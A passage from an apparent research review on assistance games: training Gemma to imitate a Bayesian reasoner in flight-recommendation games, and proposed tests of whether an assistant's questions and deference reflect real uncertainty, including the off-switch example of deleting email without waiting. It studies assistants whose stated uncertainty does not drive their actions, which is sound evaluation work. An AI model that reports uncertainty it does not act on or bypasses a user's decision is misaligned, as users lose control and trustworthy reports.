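Language models did much worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemma 2 models did not improve significantly after the first round, so they made little use of later choices. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the game to 30 rounds helped much. People playing the assistant improved more from round to round, but also fell well short of the Bayesian reasoner. The language models tested are now old, so current ones may start out better at this.

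Qiu and colleagues then trained a Gemma 2 model on games played by the Bayesian reasoner. In the final round, the trained model recommended the right flight about 71% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing, and it made the same recommendation as the reasoner 80% of the time. It also did better than a model trained on games in which the assistant always knew the right answer, even though the reasoner often guesses wrong in early rounds. The reasoner's guesses are better examples to learn from because they reflect the evidence so far, whereas an assistant that always knows the answer names the right flight even when nobody could work it out from the conversation.

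The training carried over to flights with up to eight features, to hotels, and to shopping for real products. Shopping was too complicated for the researchers to write an exact Bayesian reasoner for it. The model's accuracy on the new tasks was modestly lower, at about 64%. A model trained directly on shopping still did better at that task.

The researchers also tried the model on 30 five-round games with choices made by real people. Training still helped, but accuracy fell in the last round, even for the Bayesian reasoner. People's choices matched the preferences they had stated at the start 90% of the time in the first round but only 70% in the last. The reasoner's user model checks only whether a set of preferences is compatible with each choice. If it rules out every set that a choice contradicts, one careless choice permanently eliminates the user's true preferences. Even if people were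 consistent 90% of the time in every round and their slips were independent, only 59% would make no slips in five rounds (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). A model that imitates the reasoner may also learn this mistake.

This method gives some evidence of what the model believes, unlike the training methods that reward later turns. Qiu and colleagues asked each model how much the user cared about price, duration and so on, and calculated which flight best fit its answers. The original models recommended that flight only about half the time, while the model that had imitated the Bayesian reasoner did so 79% of the time. The trained model also revised its beliefs more after choices that revealed more about the user, which the original Gemma model didn't do.

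These results suggest that the model learned something like belief updating, even though the researchers had trained it only to copy recommendations. They don't prove this, because the model could have learned two separate habits that usually agree, one for stating beliefs and one for choosing flights. The game also had no clarifying questions and no off switch, so it can't show whether the model would use its beliefs to decide when to ask or when to let someone stop it.

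### Telling doubt from the sound of it

Counting an assistant's questions is a poor test of whether it is uncertain, because it may ask extra questions even when a request is clear, as in *CollabLLM*. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes scores for its uncertainty, between 0 and 1, beside each action. Such scores may be useful, but they aren't enough to show that an agent is uncertain, since it could act the same way whether it wrote 0.1 or 0.9.

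A better test keeps the request the same and changes a fact that affects whether a question is worth asking. An evaluator could tell an email assistant in one version that the user can restore deleted messages for a year, in another that deletion is permanent, and in a third that deletion is permanent but the user has copies of everything. An assistant that weighs what the user might lose should ask mainly when deletion is permanent and the user has no copies, while one that has learned to ask before using the delete command would ask in all three versions.

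The evaluator should then vary the user's answer. If she says she needs her receipts, the assistant should change its plan and not ask about them again. Some participants in Wu and colleagues' study complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given, which suggests it was asking out of habit. Evaluators could also adapt Qiu and colleagues' comparison of beliefs and choices by having the assistant say how likely each reading of a request is, calculating from those estimates whether a question would be worthwhile, and checking whether the assistant asks one.

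All of these tests look at behaviour, so a flexible enough set of habits could pass them. They are more convincing when the situations are unlike anything in training, but developers often can't be sure what a large model has seen. The alternative is to look inside the network. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) reports that a simple classifier can use a model's internal activity just before it replies to detect whether the user wants praise or a frank assessment. When every message explicitly requested one or the other, the classifier was right 90% to 100% of the time across four models, compared with 69% for a classifier that used only which words the message contained. But models represent intent more reliably than they act on it, as the paper's full title says.

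This shows that a model can register which of two things a user wants, but not that it can hold both possibilities at once and give each a weight, as an assistance game requires. To show this, researchers would have to find internal activity that tracks how likely each reading is, in ambiguous cases as well as clear ones, then alter it and see whether the assistant asks more or fewer questions. If the assistant's behaviour didn't change, the activity might record the doubt without affecting the decision.

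Testing whether deference comes from uncertainty is more awkward. In the email example with a user who errs 10% of the time, an assistant should wait for her decision when it is 80% sure that the deletion is good, but delete the emails without waiting when it is 98% sure. An evaluator could give the assistant more and more evidence about what she wants and see when it stops waiting. If it still waits at 98%, it is probably following a rule or a habit. The off-switch theorem predicts that an assistant deferring out of uncertainty would stop waiting, but few developers would want to release one that did.
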